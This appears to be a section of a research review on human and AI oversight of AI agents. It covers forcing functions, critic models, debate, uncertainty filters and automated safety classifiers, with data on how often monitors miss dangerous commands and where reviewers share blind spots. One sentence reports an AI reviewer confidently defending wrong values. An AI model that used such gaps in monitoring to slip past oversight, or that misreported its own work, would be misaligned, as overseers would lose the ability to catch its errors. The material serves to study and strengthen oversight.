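A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI system's answer. It may require them to decide before they see the answer, make them wait for it, or show it only when they ask. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested all three with 199 people who made decisions about the nutrition of meals. The features reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

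A supervisor can practically reach their own answer before seeing the AI's when the question is about one meal, but not when an agent has done an hour of programming. Before opening the agent's plan, the supervisor could instead write down two ways it might fail, or what evidence would justify a step such as deleting an old database. This might prompt more relevant checks, though no trial appears to have tested it on agents' work.

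Simpler ways of slowing approval, such as a delay before the approval button works, are harder to justify. A delay prevents quick approval without giving supervisors anything to look for, and they can spend it looking at their phones. With dozens of prompts a day, it could also add to the fatigue it is meant to offset.

Mitchell and colleagues want friction only at strategic points, alongside other measures. They ask agent developers to build interfaces that keep supervisors aware of what the agent is doing and help them catch up after an absence. They say organisations that use agents should preserve supervisors' skill in the work itself, rotate them to protect their attention, and train them to recognise signs of fatigue.

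Research on older automation supports some of these measures better than others. Mackworth's results with breaks support rotation, at least in monotonous watching. Aviation has long had the problem of pilots losing practice, and in 2013 the United States Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Programmers could similarly write some code without an agent, though this would take up some of the time the agent saves. Teaching supervisors to recognise fatigue looks less promising if it relies on instruction alone, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study was already aware of approving work without thinking, and called it "more of a discipline problem".

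The proposals come from a position paper that does not test whether any of them helps supervisors catch more of an agent's errors, or establish how much friction is too much. A company could investigate both questions by randomly assigning supervisors to work with or without a measure, planting errors at a realistic rate, and recording detections, false alarms and time spent. The trial would have to run for months, because fatigue, familiarity and loss of practice take time to develop, and supervisors may start clicking through a measure that worked in its first week.

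## Help from other AI systems

A second AI system can take over part of a review that a supervisor lacks the time or knowledge to do alone. There are four main arrangements:

| Kind of help | What goes in | What comes out | What the person must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | The request and the agent's work | A list of alleged flaws | Whether each flaw is real, and what the critic overlooked |
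| Debate | A question with two possible answers | An argument for each answer | Which argument is right |
| Filter | All the work, with the AI's verdict and confidence for each item | The uncertain items | The uncertain items, and how much confidence is enough |
| Checker | An action or a finished run, and the rules for judging it | Permission or refusal | The exceptions, the rules and the checker itself |

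### Critics that point out flaws

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. It received a question and an answer, and commented on specific passages of the answer. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but ChatGPT's code just checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that this check would also accept files in a folder with a similar name. A supervisor can confirm this in a minute by asking the function to open a file in "/safedir2".

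The researchers at OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, so that they would know which errors a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

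CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Longer critiques reported more bugs, both real and invented. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

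In another test, the critic examined answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The comparison may overstate the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive but mistaken critique would also lower a rating.

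The experiment used short pieces of code and a model from the GPT-4 family. Newer critics can follow an agent's whole run. The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports errors, the evidence for them, ways to recover and whether the agent is still on track. It sends this feedback to the agent, so a supervisor would see it only if the trace included it.

### When experts judge the criticism

Someone who receives a list of alleged flaws has to work out which are real. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to do this for 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI systems, which could read the papers' files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours on the task.

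| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and may have included more minor points. Even so, the AI systems raised many serious problems, including some that no human reviewer mentioned.

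Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear. A common mistake was to claim that a paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The paper included a procedure for this, and the scientist could refute the criticism by citing the relevant lines.

Criticisms of code were harder to check. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's code, and said they rarely do this themselves because of the time it takes. Another had Claude check four criticisms of one paper's code, including one that an earlier Claude model had written. A third accepted four criticisms of another paper while noting their own lack of expertise in the analysis. A fourth agreed that a comparison looked unfair but wrote, "I didn't examine their code".

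These remarks come from a few comments, so they don't show how often scientists accepted a criticism without checking it. But the study uses the ratings as ground truth, and scientists based some of them on plausibility or on another AI system's opinion. For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms, and the two agreed about correctness 86% of the time. They would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because both rated most criticisms correct.

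A supervisor with an AI critic will often know less than these scientists and have less time. It would help if the critic supplied a test with each alleged flaw, such as the path to "/safedir2", so the supervisor could see the failure without trusting the description.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A human judge has to settle only the points they disagree on, which may be much easier than answering the question alone.

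The best-known test is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Human judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while the AI debaters could quote from the text and a program verified the quotations. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Much of the benefit may depend on this gap in knowledge, since the judges could only get facts about the story from the debaters.

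*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler form of debate. The study was part of Google DeepMind's work on "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise AI that may be more capable than they are. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Some saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They did no better than people without help, and the researchers suspect that these participants may have ignored both arguments.

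This is weak evidence against debate in general, because neither side could answer the other and the judges could search the web themselves. In the customer database example, a debater could point out the nightly import of orders only if it had access to the list of scheduled jobs. Two debaters that had read only the plan could argue at length about deleting the old copy and never mention the import.

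### A filter that decides what people see

A filter sends the supervisor only the items where their attention is most likely to help. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, an AI system searched the web for evidence and produced 50 verdicts for each of 1,918 sentences. The majority verdict became its answer, and the share of verdicts that agreed with it became its confidence. People decided the 280 sentences for which confidence was 62% or lower.

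| Who decides | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The AI was more accurate overall, but people were better on the sentences it was unsure about, so combining the two was more accurate than either alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

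The filter also keeps people from seeing the AI's confident errors. By these figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people never saw. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. Similarly, if an agent confidently overlooked the nightly import, the supervisor would never receive the plan for review.

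Quotations and search results for the uncertain sentences also improved an individual's accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% in groups tested over the same period. This gain is a fairer measure of the benefit than the much larger difference in the table, because some people in the later experiment had already practised the task.

Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence did not significantly improve accuracy. When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from about 71% to as much as 86%, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that help is useful when it lets people verify an answer.

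The benefit did not last. In a later round, more practised participants were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer improved their judgements of the uncertain sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made those judgements worse. An employer who finds that a display helps new reviewers would therefore need to test it again once those reviewers have gained experience.

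### Checkers that replace the person

When an automated checker reviews an agent's actions, as the classifier in Claude Code's Auto mode does, the supervisor does not see the routine ones. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way or asks the supervisor. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the supervisor for permission. The supervisor may then have to decide about an unusual action after not following the run for an hour.

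Anthropic reports that Auto mode's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of recent sessions at the company Gusto. It treats this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks. But, like an approval rate, the figure does not separate dangerous actions from false alarms.

Other checkers judge finished work. The one in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) receives a description of a software problem and the code change an agent wrote, and estimates the probability that the agent succeeded. The program that runs the checker cuts off code changes after 60,000 characters, so the checker can't detect defects beyond that point.

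Some results support replacing human judges with AI systems. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes an experiment with 55 AI development tasks in which a judging agent was as reliable as human evaluators. The agent could inspect intermediate steps and did much better than a model that saw only the final output. But in *AgentHorizon* (2026), eleven models judging long runs on a computer still struggled to notice subtle failures in runs that looked complete, and giving them tools did not consistently help.

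### What a second checker adds

A company might keep both an automated checker and a person, and stop an action if either objects. Let *d*₁ be the detection rate of the first checker and *r* the share of its misses that the second one catches. Then

combined detection rate = *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁) × *r*.

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those 116, or about 5%.

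| | Dangerous commands stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both, as observed | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both, if their errors were independent | About 953 | 90.5% |

If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's misses, or about 16. They caught fewer, and the shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce if the 1,053 cases were separate. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few commands that were hard for both people and the classifier could explain the shortfall.

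Even if the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, adding the testers would have raised the combined detection rate by only 1.5 percentage points, because they caught so little. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would raise the combined rate to 95.6%. Participants in Yan's experiment refused 60% of the actions that went too far, but nobody knows whether they would do as well with commands that a classifier had missed.

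The second checker also adds false alarms. In Anthropic's data, people stopped one extra command for about every 175 dangerous ones. If one command in 100 were dangerous and people refused 3% of the harmless ones, as in the earlier illustration, they would refuse about 500 harmless commands for each extra dangerous one they stopped. A company would do better to have people review a few high-stakes actions carefully than to have them repeat all of the classifier's work.

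### Shared blind spots

Two checkers have a shared blind spot when they tend to miss the same errors. One cause is that both lack the same information. For example, if neither can see the list of scheduled jobs, neither is likely to discover the nightly import. Similar training can also leave two models ignorant of the same fact or lead them to make the same wrong assumption.

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether AI reviewers could find the errors in five short programs, each of which broke a specialised rule in a field such as aviation or medicine. Four AI reviewers examined each program five times without being told the rule. All four missed an error in medical coding every time. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five attempts, but the other three never did, and Claude confidently defended the wrong values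 each time.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and program, the reviewer either caught the error every time or missed it every time. Asking the same system again would have added almost nothing, while asking a different one sometimes helped. Tests based on a written specification caught all five errors, but Zietsman knew where the errors were when the tests were written. He calls the results directional. In an earlier experiment with textbook bugs, the AI reviewer missed none. The later experiment still shows how a specification can help when several reviewers lack the same knowledge.

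Kim and colleagues found signs of shared blind spots in a much larger set of work. They paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and checked whether both made the same point. This happened in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this difference comes from review length. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 25% of pairs, while two identical lists of nine match in 11%. AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine, so length might explain a twofold difference but not the sevenfold one they found.

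A single AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. Adding two more reviewers increased this to 59%, but it would have reached about 74% if the three had missed criticisms independently of one another.

### Can a team beat its better member?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Teams tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse than it when that was the AI. They also tended to do worse on decisions than on creating content such as text.

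This is a reason not to add a person to every automated check on the assumption that two reviewers are better than one. If the person makes the final decision, they can overrule a correct verdict as well as a wrong one. If either reviewer can stop an action, adding the person can't reduce the detection rate, but the extra false alarms may do more harm than the extra detections prevent.

Despite the average result, a well-designed team could still outperform both the person and the AI working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before current agents, and in many of them people decided every case with AI advice. Jain and colleagues instead gave people only the cases on which they were likely to do better than the AI, and the team outperformed both. This is consistent with the meta-analysis because people had the advantage on those cases. As AI systems improve, people may have the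 advantage on fewer cases, or only on different kinds of cases.

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer that did not exist. This improvement matters more if a programmer has to investigate every reported bug than if another program can easily test them.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed to answer questions about human preferences. In the aquarium task, an AI system might find every ticket price faster than the family could, but only the family can decide whether to compare weekday or weekend visits. A person can settle such a preference in the specification before the run, without checking all of the agent's work afterwards.

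### Who judges the checker?

One objection to automated checkers is that someone still has to judge whether the checker is sound. Supporters can reply that a company tests a checker on a limited set of items and then uses it on many more. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) did this with an automated judge of financial spreadsheets. For each of 109 criteria, the researchers prepared one spreadsheet that met the criterion and one that clearly violated it, and ran the judge three times on each. The judge missed the violation in 11 of 327 runs (3.4%) and raised one false alarm in the 327 runs on spreadsheets that met the criterion.

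That is a strong result, but people had first written 109 explicit criteria and examples with known answers. Without such help, a judge can do much worse. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI judges assessed how agents had prepared neuroscience data for reuse. Their ratings correlated only weakly with a human evaluator's (about 0.25), while two human evaluators' ratings correlated at 0.61. When the judges had a human-made reference solution, their correlation with the human rose to about 0.50, but the judges agreed more closely with each other (0.73).

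Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when AI systems judged criticisms of scientific papers. The systems agreed with each other about a criticism's significance 85% to 89% of the time, but they agreed with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time. The scientists agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their judgments were not a firm standard either.

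In one case from that study, Gemini found that the code for a wireless measuring system took about two readings per second, although the paper claimed 800. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, rejected the criticism because the published code might not have been the code used in the experiment. Both scientists who rated the criticism considered it correct and significant. A supervisor who saw only the criticisms that GPT-5.4 approved would have missed this one.

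When an AI system checks another system's work, people can judge the checker on a sample instead of judging every item. But a random sample of what the checker approves may reveal little. If one command in 100 is dangerous and the checker catches 89% of those, a person who reviewed 1,000 approved commands perfectly would find about one that was dangerous. Deliberately planting errors gives a usable count of the checker's misses much sooner, provided people know the right answers without relying on the checker.
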